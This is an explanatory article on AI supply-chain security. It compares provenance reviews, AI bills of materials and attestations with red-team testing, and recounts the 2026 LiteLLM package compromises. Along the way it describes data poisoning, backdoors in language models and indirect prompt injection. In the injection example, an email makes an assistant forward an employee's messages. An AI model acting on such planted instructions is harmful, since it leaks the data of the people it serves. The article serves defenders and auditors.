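# Reviewing where an AI system's parts come from and testing it under attack: how the two assessments differ and fit together

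## What are the parts of an AI system, and at what points can each be attacked?

An AI system is software built around one or more trained models. A model is a large file of learned numbers, called weights. Other software has to load it, pass it text or images, give it documents to consult and act on its output. A company that offers a customer-service assistant has usually written only a small part of this. The model comes from an AI laboratory, the code libraries come from volunteers and vendors, and much of the training data comes from strangers on the web. An artifact is any stored object that goes into the system, such as a weights file, a dataset, a library release or a prompt template. An artifact's provenance is the record of where it came from, what went into it and who changed it.

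Two kinds of security assessment apply to such a system. A provenance review examines where the artifacts came from, whether anyone has altered them, and what they contain. *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025), guidance from Google Cloud's security office, lists the basic questions: where an artifact came from, who wrote, changed or trained it, which datasets went into it, and which source code produced it. In runtime attack testing, often called red teaming, testers attack the running system through its inputs, as an adversary would, and measure what happens.

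### From raw data to a running service

Building an AI system starts with collecting data. Developers of large language models, the kind behind chatbots, use programs to copy web pages in bulk, then filter out duplicates and errors. Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore attempt data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to make the resulting model behave as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a weakness in datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the pages. A new owner of one of those domains can change what later downloaders receive. If the dataset's publisher recorded a hash of each item, a short value computed from its content, downloaders can detect the change because the new content won't match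 the hash.

In pretraining, a developer runs this data through a training program that adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. An attacker can target the program, its libraries or its settings. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from an open project of the standards body OASIS, describes how a compromised Python package could silently modify the training data. It also warns about tampering with the mixture settings, which control how much text comes from each kind of source, for example 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Changing those shares can change the model's slant, and the developer can detect the change only if it kept a tamper-proof record of the intended mixture.

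Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, for example to make the model follow instructions or handle a particular trade. The organisation that does it is often not the one that first trained the model. An attacker can poison the smaller dataset, or may have compromised the model before fine-tuning. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a backdoor survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training. Ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors because their questions do not contain the trigger.

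Before release, somebody usually converts the weights to another file format or quantizes them, for example by storing each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. The smaller file runs on cheaper hardware. It often keeps the original's name but behaves slightly differently. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result in which attackers could exploit common quantization methods to produce a harmful model from a full-precision original that looked benign. A defender who tests only the original would miss this, so testing needs to cover the copy that will run.

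Publishers then distribute the weights through a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face from which anyone can download them. The copy on the server may differ from the one the developer made. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a malicious insider who exploits misconfigured storage permissions to alter weights, compromising many downstream applications at once. Comparing the file's hash with one the developer signed would expose the change.

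In the next stage, integration, developers connect the model to libraries, a prompt template that frames each request, filters that screen inputs and outputs, and tools such as email or a database. Many also add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. Attackers can use any of these components to get into the system. Whoever controls a filter can switch it off for chosen users while monitoring shows nothing unusual, and anyone who can get a document into the store can add text to the model's input.

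Last, an operator serves the system, running it on machines that answer users' requests. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) observe in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a routing rule at this stage can send users to a different version of the model without any change to a model file. An operator can detect this by logging which version produced each answer, but most serving software does not keep such a log by default.

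How much of this chain an organisation can inspect depends on how it gets its model. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, part of an open guide from the software security foundation OWASP, distinguishes three arrangements. With a hosted model, the supplier keeps the weights and runs them, and the customer is responsible for its own application, prompts, documents and permissions. An organisation that downloads a model must also check the file and secure the machines. An organisation that trains or fine-tunes a model is also responsible for the data, the training pipeline and the decision to release. Products mix these arrangements, sometimes within a single request, so the guide recommends assigning responsibility for each component separately.

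### A bad library and a bad email

Early in 2026, an intruder got into the system that builds and publishes LiteLLM, a popular library for calling models, and put out a release with extra code that copied passwords and cloud keys off any machine that installed it. Because this code is outside the model and does not affect what the model writes, a tester who judges an assistant built on that release by its replies could send ten thousand hostile messages and find nothing. A provenance reviewer could compare the release with its public source, check the identity of the build system, and examine the new code. An operator might also notice the theft as network traffic to an address that the library does not need to contact.

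Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read their inboxes and send mail. An outsider emails an employee and includes instructions for the model to forward certain messages elsewhere. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads those instructions and may follow them. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions reach the model through a document, web page or tool result. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to the way language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that somebody typed into a form.

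Every artifact in the second system is genuine. The weights are the developer's own, the libraries are clean, and the email did not exist at the time of the review. To find this fault, a tester has to send the assistant such emails and count how often it complies. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. In daily use, the warning sign is an outgoing message that no employee asked for.

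### What a hash, a signature and an attestation prove

Provenance reviews rely heavily on cryptography, but its results are easy to overinterpret. A file's hash changes if any byte changes, so a downloaded file with the same hash as the developer's copy is, for all practical purposes, identical to it. A match doesn't show that the developer's copy was sound. Also, an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash printed beside it.

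A signature fixes that last weakness. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of a given key or identity approved exactly this file. It does not prove that the file is harmless or that the key was still under its owner's control. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* points out that a model is a bundle of files. Besides the weights, it includes a tokenizer (which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes), a vocabulary, configuration files and sometimes code. A change to any of these can change what the model does, so signing only the weights leaves the rest unprotected.

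An attestation is a signed statement about how an artifact was produced, for example that a certain build system made this release from a certain version of the source. *Software attestations*, part of the SLSA framework for securing software supply chains, describes attestations as a generalisation of ordinary signing, where the signature covers only the artifact or its hash. This added information lets a program enforce a rule, such as refusing any release from an unknown build system.

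An attestation proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement can still be false, incomplete, or true but useless. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor. The model carries a valid chain of attestations because the cluster did produce it.

### How NIST and OWASP divide the attacks

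Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks into two stages. During training, an attacker who controls some of the data, the weights or the code can poison the model. After deployment, the attacker manipulates the model's inputs, either by writing to it directly or by planting text in something it will read. Backdoor attacks span both stages, since the attacker has to plant the behaviour in training and supply the trigger later. The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-driven nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to conventional cybersecurity.

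OWASP uses three groups: development-time threats, input threats, and other threats to a system in operation. The last group is the main addition. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* covers ordinary break-ins that target parts specific to AI, as when an intruder changes the weights on a live server or edits the database from which the system retrieves documents. It also covers attacks on the memory that some assistants keep between conversations. In its example, an attacker sends a customer-support system a request containing an invented return policy. One of the system's assistants saves a summary to a shared store, and the others repeat the false policy to customers until someone finds and removes the entry. A log of who wrote each entry, and when, would help staff trace it.

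| Attack | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | OWASP AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web pages in training data | Training stage | Development-time threat |
| Library release that steals passwords | Outside the taxonomy | Generic supply-chain threat, with the detail left to other guides |
| Email that hijacks an assistant | Deployment stage | Input threat |
| Hostile document in a retrieval store | Deployment stage | Input threat or conventional runtime threat, depending on how it got there |
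| Intruder alters weights on a live server | Break-in outside the taxonomy | Conventional runtime threat |

Roughly, NIST sorts attacks by how they exploit machine learning, and OWASP sorts them by where the attacker gets in. For example, the password-stealing library falls outside NIST's taxonomy, but the same tampered library would fall inside it if it planted a backdoor during training, because the taxonomy includes control of third-party source code among an attacker's capabilities. OWASP's groups can overlap, because its development-time chapter classifies tampering with documents that a model consults in operation as data poisoning, while its runtime chapter treats much the same thing as a conventional attack.

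An organisation cannot tell from either scheme which assessment to run. For example, altering the weights on a live server is a runtime event, but comparing the weight file's hash with the approved one is a much more reliable way to detect the change than sending hostile prompts.

### Readable parts and unreadable parts

Cesarano and Monperrus start from the artifacts, which are closer to what a reviewer examines. They arrange the software behind an AI system in four layers: data acquisition, training, inference (which includes integration), and a shared substrate of build systems, containers and monitoring tools. Across these layers they separate symbolic artifacts from trained ones. Symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts, prompt templates and serving configurations, have explicit logic, and a reader can infer their behaviour from their contents or regenerate the artifacts from source.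 Trained artifacts include weights, fine-tuning adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a base model), merged models and quantized copies. Their behaviour depends on numbers that training produced, and inspection alone does not reveal it. Chuvakin draws the same contrast, saying that ordinary code can be inspected but manual review of a model is impossible.

In practice, the line between parts that people can read and parts they can't is less clear. A prompt template is easy to read, but its effect on a model depends on the weights. Readable code is also only useful if somebody has time to read it.

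Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, with at least one for each job in the four layers, and included only projects whose production use they could confirm from a primary source. They then used each project's package manager to identify its dependencies. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and including indirect dependencies brings the count to 11,508 packages. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code and the rest adds about 309 million, for a total of roughly 392 million. An operator who chooses these projects therefore also takes on nearly four lines of other code for every line in the projects themselves. The shared substrate accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines, so a large part of the exposure has little to do with AI.

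The stack is a composite, and a small firm that calls a hosted model would install far less of it, though its supplier also has a stack, which the firm cannot see. In other respects the count is too low, because the researchers did not trace indirect dependencies for C and C++ components, and their dependency graph omits things that programs load only when they run, such as graphics drivers. A line count also doesn't measure how many lines contain a fault, but it does show that nobody is going to review such a system by reading all of it.

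Cesarano and Monperrus then name four properties that ordinary software can have and AI systems currently lack. One is verifiability, the ability to confirm independently that an artifact is what its producer claims. An outsider can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source under the same conditions and comparing hashes, and a mismatch reveals tampering. Training does not repeat exactly, because processors finish their work in varying order, which changes the rounding errors, and the differences compound over millions of steps. Two honest runs therefore give different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. The researchers' most practical suggestion is to use hashes to check the steps that do repeat, such as data preparation and quantization, and to rely on attestations about procedure only for the training step.

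Versioning means being able to pin a whole system to a known combination of parts and return to it later. AI systems have many dependencies that aren't listed in any manifest. An adapter works only with the exact base model it was trained on, and a search index works only with the model that built it. If an operator updates one and forgets the other, no error appears. Customers of a hosted model are worse off, because the supplier can replace the model under the same name and leave them no way to go back. This undermines testing as much as review, because the system that passed the test may no longer be the one in use.

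Observability is the ability to notice a change in behaviour and trace it to the part that caused it. Conventional software tends to crash when its parts stop working together, whereas an AI system keeps running but gives plausible, slightly worse answers. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a retrieval system whose answers deteriorate over two weeks in which the team rebuilt the index, tightened a filter and edited the prompt. The dashboards show normal speed and error rates, so the team may learn of the problem only from complaints. They propose tagging every response with the versions of all the parts that produced it, then watching for statistical shifts.

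Traceability is the ability to list everything that went into an artifact and everything that came out of it. Merged models and models trained to imitate another model's output have several parents. The researchers believe existing attestation formats cannot represent this because they were built for products with a single parent. Suppliers also have commercial and legal reasons to keep their sources private. The consequences became clear in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image-text pairs used to train several well-known image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it, and nobody could produce a full list.

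## What has to be written down before a provenance review can begin, and who requires it?

A provenance review starts from a list of parts, which was missing in the LAION-5B case. Software developers call such a list a software bill of materials, or SBOM. It is a machine-readable inventory of a program's components, with their versions and producers. An AI SBOM, or AIBOM, adds the models and datasets. A reviewer uses it to decide which files to hash, which signatures to check and which suppliers to question, and so will probably never look at a part that is missing from it.

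Most SBOMs use one of two open formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, and both now have fields for models and datasets. A shared format lets one organisation's software read another's list, but it doesn't settle which facts the list must contain. Government cybersecurity agencies published two answers to that in 2026.

### The G7 list and the general one

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which consists of the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*, working with the EU Commission. The elements listed in its seven clusters add up to 50, although *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from a US think tank, gives the total as 48.

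| Cluster | Elements | What the agencies ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the SBOM, when, with which tool and in which format; its version and signature; the stage of development it describes; which components include or derive from others |
| System | 9 | Name, producer, version and date; the components; how data moves between them and to outside services; what happens to users' data; types of input and output; intended use |
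| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, version, date and producer; hash and hash algorithm; known limits and lineage (the models it derives from); architecture and size; inputs and outputs; training methods; licence; links to documentation |
| Datasets | 10 | Name, identifier, purpose and content; hash; origin and processing; statistics; sensitivity; tools and parent datasets; licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list if one exists |
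| Security | 4 | Protective controls, certifications, the producer's security contact file, and a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security measurements such as robustness, and operating figures such as uptime |

The hash and lineage elements are probably the most useful to a reviewer, since the hash identifies the file and the lineage points to earlier models that may need their own review. The last cluster can include results from runtime attack testing, though the agencies don't say which tests to run.

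The list of elements has some odd gaps. A supplier could fill in the model hash by hashing only the weights, leaving out the model's other files. Datasets have a hash but no version, date or hash algorithm, all of which are included for models. No element is specifically for prompt templates. The agencies also considered including a system's level of autonomy, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but left it out because countries may deal with it in other rules.

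Friedman and Leiserson object more broadly, arguing in their memo that a list of minimum elements should set a baseline in clearly defined terms. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years. The G7 list is voluntary, and elements such as "security controls" are so open-ended that two suppliers could describe the same system in ways no program could compare.

The second document, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), came out in July and applies to all software. The US cybersecurity agency wrote it with partners in more than a dozen countries. It has 17 data fields, nine about the SBOM itself and eight about each component, and six practices. CISA adds no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 list, which the G7 agencies describe as an addition to the general elements. An AI supplier who follows the guidance therefore needs both lists.

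The G7 list overlaps heavily with the general list, which has a counterpart for all ten G7 metadata elements, for example. The G7 list mainly adds material that isn't code. CISA allows an SBOM to leave out non-code files, so a supplier could follow the general guidance and omit the weights and every dataset. CISA's practices are more detailed on some points that the G7 list covers only briefly. The SBOM should cover indirect dependencies as well as direct ones, each new release should get its own SBOM, and the author should state whether the information missing from an empty field is unknown or withheld.

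### A sample entry

Suppose an insurer buys an assistant from a supplier that made it by fine-tuning an open-weight model on old claims letters. Part of the AI SBOM might look like this (the product and its details are invented):

| Element | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Claims Assistant 8B | Supplier's choice |
| Model version | 2.1 | Automatic, from the release system |
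| Model hash value and algorithm | 9f2c…41ab, SHA-256 | Automatic, computed from the file |
| Model properties | Transformer, 8 billion parameters | Automatic, read from the model's files |
| Model description: lineage | Fine-tuned from an open-weight base model, version 3 | Supplier's word, unless the training system recorded it |
| Model license | Apache 2.0 | Copied automatically, but the supplier's word that it is correct |
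| Dataset name | Claims letters 2019–2024 | Supplier's choice |
| Dataset hash | 71d0…c8e5 | Automatic, computed from the file |
| Dataset statistical properties | 40,000 letters, mean length 310 words | Automatic |
| Dataset provenance | An insurer's archive; a contractor removed the names | Supplier's word |
| Dataset sensitivity | No personal data | Supplier's word, though a scanner could catch some errors |
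| Dataset license | Withheld | Supplier's decision |

Software can fill in most of the information that identifies an artifact. The artifact's history is harder to fill in, and it matters most for data poisoning. An insurer worried about tampered letters would want to know who handled the archive before training, but the only evidence in this entry is one sentence from the supplier.

The automatic fields have problems too. The insurer can recompute a hash only if it has the file, which it won't if the supplier hosts the model. Friedman and Leiserson note that hashing is awkward for very large datasets and for collections that keep changing, such as a shared document store. They also warn against identifying a model by name alone, since organisations reuse and abbreviate names. Their proposed starting list separates facts a supplier can usually obtain, such as where it got a dataset, from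 facts that are harder to establish, such as the dataset's underlying sources, country of origin and history of cleaning and filtering.

### Having the training platform write the list

Reviewers can rely less on the supplier's word if somebody else oversees the training. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source prototype from Ghent University that does this. A developer submits a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of training passes, but cannot run other code on the platform or log in to its machines. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records the inputs, settings, software environment and results. It then hashes the files, signs an attestation that links inputs to outputs, and issues a signed AIBOM in CycloneDX format. Outsiders can check the signature and, if they have the files, the hashes.

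This prevents several kinds of false report. A developer can't train on one dataset file and list another, because the platform hashes the file it used. The developer also can't misstate the settings, swap in a different model afterwards or inflate the test scores, because the altered files would no longer match the signed record. A developer who trained a model elsewhere would have to break into the platform or steal its signing key to give that model a genuine AIBOM from the platform.

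The platform hashes whatever dataset the developer uploads, so if the developer misdescribes where the data came from, the signed record will contain an accurate hash and a false history. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format would pass, because the platform checks the data's structure, not its quality or the intent behind it. An attacker who stole the signing key could forge records for every user, because the prototype has only one key pair.

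Generating an AIBOM added about 0.4 seconds, whether training had taken 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Those were small jobs on a single machine, and the security claims are based on a threat analysis, not on attempts by outside attackers. The bigger drawback is that the prototype accepts only pre-approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression, so a laboratory could not use it to train a large language model with its own code. It also covers only training, so a later change during deployment would not appear in the record.

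Other researchers have used secure hardware, in which a protected part of the processor runs the code and signs a statement of what ran. That could allow more varied code, but it requires particular chips, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. A tool called ALOHA instead builds an AIBOM after the fact from whatever a publisher has posted on Hugging Face. This is much easier to adopt, but if the publisher's account is false, the AIBOM will be too.

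### What is binding

Both lists of minimum elements are voluntary. The clearest legal duty to keep an SBOM is in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products on the EU market. Manufacturers must draw up a machine-readable SBOM that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies". A list of direct dependencies alone would miss more than half of the packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's reference stack. The clause also does not mention weights or datasets, although the European Commission may later specify the SBOM's format and elements. The SBOM goes into the technical file, which authorities can demand, and the manufacturer decides whether customers see it.

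Two other duties in the Act are closer to the assessments themselves. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when using other people's components, including free open-source ones, and must regularly test and review the product's security. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to law firm Jones Day's briefing *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents has applied since 11 September 2026.

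The EU's AI Act does not specifically require an AI SBOM. For systems it classes as high-risk, Annex IV requires technical documentation that includes the software components, the training methods, the datasets and their provenance, and the testing procedures. An AI SBOM could supply a good part of that. The European Commission's official online text of *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components. The same sentence, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also covers inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

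A provider would probably need both a provenance review and runtime attack testing to show that it had dealt with the article's whole list, though the article prescribes neither. A reviewer can check where pre-trained components came from, and a tester can try hostile inputs. The article does not name prompt injection, but prompt injection arguably counts as an input designed to make the model err.

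These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the delay does not cover the separate duties on general-purpose models, which already apply.

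A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a list of code packages and ignore poisoning.

In the United States, pressure to document an AI system's components comes mainly through purchasing, and most of the requirements are still only proposed. CISA states that its elements create no new requirements. Friedman and Leiserson have drafted language that would give an official 540 days to define a minimum AIBOM and another 180 to write it into procurement rules. Until then, contractors would have to keep an internal inventory of software, models, datasets and services, good enough to tell quickly whether a new vulnerability affects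 the product. Similar duties already exist: the payment card industry's security standard requires an inventory of custom software and its third-party components, and Congress has required federal contractors to certify that they do not use components from three Chinese chip companies.

### What suppliers leave out, and whether the list helps

There is little evidence on how complete suppliers' disclosures are. Friedman and Leiserson report that many of the largest commercial model developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the fields on origin will often be empty for the most widely used models. They do not count how often this happens. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that model cards, the descriptions that publishers post beside their models, are written by hand, with no guarantee that they are complete or accurate. Unfamiliarity is also part of the problem, since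 only about half of the respondents to a 2024 survey they cite knew what an SBOM was.

Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields that are hard to fill in and have suppliers mark them as unknown, partly because repeated blanks might embarrass suppliers into disclosing more. This seems right for a provenance review too, because a reviewer who sees "withheld" beside the training data knows the question is open and can ask for a third-party assessment or plan more testing.

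Supporters of inventories mainly argue that they save time. When somebody discovers a dangerous component, an organisation with good SBOMs can search those instead of every machine. CISA expects this to shorten the response significantly but gives no measurements. The argument is strongest for code, because software can check the list against existing public vulnerability databases. A model with a suspected backdoor is harder to trace, because the search works only if suppliers have recorded lineage, which is one of the fields they find hardest to document.

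Organisations may produce an SBOM and then do nothing with it. Checking that an SBOM exists and is well formed is easy, which Friedman and Leiserson count as an advantage because it keeps compliance costs down. But a well-formed SBOM can still be wrong, and CISA's minimum elements do not cover checks of accuracy or completeness. The G7 agencies say that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient alone and has to feed into vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Friedman and Leiserson also warn that, without agreed minimum elements, companies may spend heavily on collecting data that does little to manage risk.

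On this evidence, an inventory improves security only when somebody uses it. A customer can recompute the hashes of the files it holds and scan the product for components that the supplier didn't list. It can also ask the supplier, for instance, which of its products had installed the tampered LiteLLM release. A supplier with a working inventory could answer the same day.

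## What does a review of code and libraries check, and why can a correctly signed release still be malicious?

Once an inventory has identified the code in a system, a reviewer checks whether that code is safe to run. Most of this work is ordinary software security. The reviewer finds every package the system installs, pins the exact files, looks up known flaws, inspects code that runs automatically, and establishes who built each release and from which source. Twice in 2026, attackers published malware with valid signatures through a project's own release system.

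### From the package list to the build record

Developers usually declare only the packages they use directly, often with a range of acceptable versions. A package manager, the program that downloads and installs packages, then chooses an exact version of each one and of every package they depend on. The reviewer needs this resolved list because it includes the indirect dependencies. After an attack on the LiteLLM library in March 2026, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that people who had never chosen the library could be affected, because an agent framework or other tool might have installed it for them. A resolved list can also show that a system does not include a compromised package. When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python library in May, LiteLLM could tell its users that its software did not install that library.

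The next step is to pin, or fix, each dependency to an exact file. A lock file records the version and hash of every package, and the package manager refuses a file whose hash differs. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the public registry of Python packages, warns that a plain list of names and versions is not a lock file. One version can include several files for different operating systems, and until July 2026 someone with a stolen publishing token could have added another file to a years-old version. PyPI now rejects additions to releases more than 14 days old. Its announcement, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, says PyPI knew of no abuse of this gap. Container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, have a similar weakness. A label such as "latest" can later point to a different image, so a careful operator pins the image's hash instead.

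The reviewer then looks up each pinned version in a public database of known flaws. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) describes a LiteLLM flaw that could let outsiders reach management functions without logging in. A scanner can check a whole list this way, but it finds only flaws already reported, so the reviewer has to keep repeating the check while the system is in use.

After the March attack on LiteLLM, the company told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once it had verified one. In April it disclosed an SQL injection flaw in every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so anyone still on 1.82.6 had avoided the malware but was exposed to this flaw. Attackers were trying to exploit it about 36 hours after the advisory reached the main vulnerability feeds, according to the security vendor Penligent. Upgrading can also create problems. *Securing the AI Supply Chain*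 (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found that incompatible dependencies were among the most frequent problems in a sample of 753 security discussions by AI developers.

Some of a package's code can run before anyone uses the package. Packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, can run scripts during installation, and Python processes certain files every time it starts. All three attacks described below used one of these mechanisms. A reviewer should look for start-up files unrelated to the package's purpose, and for compressed or scrambled code, which legitimate libraries seldom need.

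Finally, the reviewer checks the release's attestation to learn which system built it and from which source.

### in-toto and the SLSA levels

Many build attestations use a format from in-toto, an open framework for recording how software gets made. An in-toto attestation contains the hashes of the files it covers, a label for the kind of claim, and the claim itself.

in-toto can also cover a chain of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files should pass between them. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A verifier can then confirm that the right parties did the work and that the files leaving one step are the ones that entered the next. If somebody swapped a file between testing and packaging, the hashes would not match.

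SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how much a build record can be trusted. According to SLSA's *Build*, Level 1 requires only a record of how the producer built the package, which helps catch mistakes but is easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened build service and addresses tampering during the build.

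Level 3 mainly adds isolation. Under SLSA, a Level 3 service must make it impossible for a build to plant false entries in a cache (a store of files kept for reuse) that another build uses, reach the service's secrets, such as its signing key, or influence the environment of a later build. The customer then trusts the build service, rather than every developer who can influence the build, as at Level 2. The presentation *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* suggests testing this isolation by asking whether an attacker who has fully taken over a build job could still produce a trusted attestation.

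Even a Level 3 build service doesn't check whether the source code is malicious. If someone submits malicious source, the service will build it as written and record the build accurately.

### The LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026

Companies use LiteLLM to call models from many suppliers through one interface, so a server that runs it often holds the keys to a company's accounts with all of them. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by two LiteLLM staff (Jensen and Wang, 2026), traced the October attack to a mistake on 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key went into a public code repository. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but never revoked the master key.

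On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter an experimental platform where the company ran coding agents. The platform held a GitHub access token so its agents could propose code changes. Nobody had limited the token to that job. It belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and it gave the attacker control of every repository without another two-factor login. The attacker then used this access to steal tokens from two engineers.

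LiteLLM keeps its release process in a separate repository. The attacker tried to change the process to fetch the code from a malicious repository, but could not get the necessary approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and make the change.

LiteLLM normally requires one engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. It had relaxed this rule earlier that week to allow more frequent releases, so any other engineer could approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that somebody with the owner's token could also have removed the device requirement.

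LiteLLM later acknowledged that the pipeline itself built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0. The pipeline had fetched the code from a repository with almost the same name as the real one, but with an extra hyphen. The release reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. Staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and it was off PyPI by 13:23. The affected container images stayed available for up to another hour.

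The release contained three extra files. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026), an analysis by the security firm SafeDep, reports that the code in these files ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. The code collected passwords, cloud credentials and the model suppliers' keys, and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. It also checked every hour for further code to run.

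The cloud security company Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000, according to Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) points out that this figure includes automated copies, so it is not a count of infected machines. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

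### What would have caught it

The March attack was separate and used a simpler method. Attackers obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a compromised security scanner in LiteLLM's build system. They uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the official pipeline. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined them. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI itself timed the upload and the quarantine.

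| Check | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid attestation from the usual pipeline | Would have caught it, had LiteLLM already been issuing attestations | Would probably have passed it |
| Existing pin with a hash | Would have kept it out | Would have kept it out |
| Three-day wait before upgrading | Would have kept it out | Would have kept it out |
| Comparison with the public source | Would have caught it | Would have caught it |
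| Test of the model's answers | Would have missed it | Would have missed it |

After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing, in which a registry accepts short-lived credentials from an approved workflow instead of a stored token. This also lets users see when a release did not come from the usual workflow. The change was a sensible response, but in October the attacker controlled the workflow. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the signature and origin therefore looked correct. A stricter check could have compared the code's source repository with the expected one, but only if the attestation recorded where the pipeline fetched the code, not just which repository ran the release.

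A pin keeps a system on the files it already has, which was enough here to protect anyone pinned to an earlier version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time of the March attack were unpinned and fetched the newest version automatically. But a pin does not detect malware, so a developer who updated the lock file during the two hours in October would have recorded the malicious file's hash as the approved one.

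Waiting before installing a new release gives other people time to find problems in it. PyPI suggests three days as an example, far longer than either LiteLLM release stayed available. The wait helps only if someone examines the release, but that person need not be a victim, since security researchers regularly scan new packages. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, and three days would have been too long for the flaw that attackers began exploiting after 36 hours. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with vulnerability scanning, and two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default.

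Comparing the release with its source would have been the most direct way to detect the October malware. Singh found that no public commit (a saved version of the source code) in the official repository contained the added files or the build setting that included them. However, the release also didn't match the commit its version tag pointed to. It matched a later commit, except for the malicious additions and four small edits that also appeared in legitimate releases. A program that rejected every difference would have rejected legitimate LiteLLM releases too, so a reviewer would have needed to know which differences were normal.

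Testing the model's answers would have found nothing, since the malware ran outside the model.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and the argument about Level 3

On 11 May 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious artifacts across 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. One of the packages has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The attack was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, whose malware stole developers' credentials and spread to more than 170 packages, including Mistral's library and guardrails-ai, which checks model outputs.

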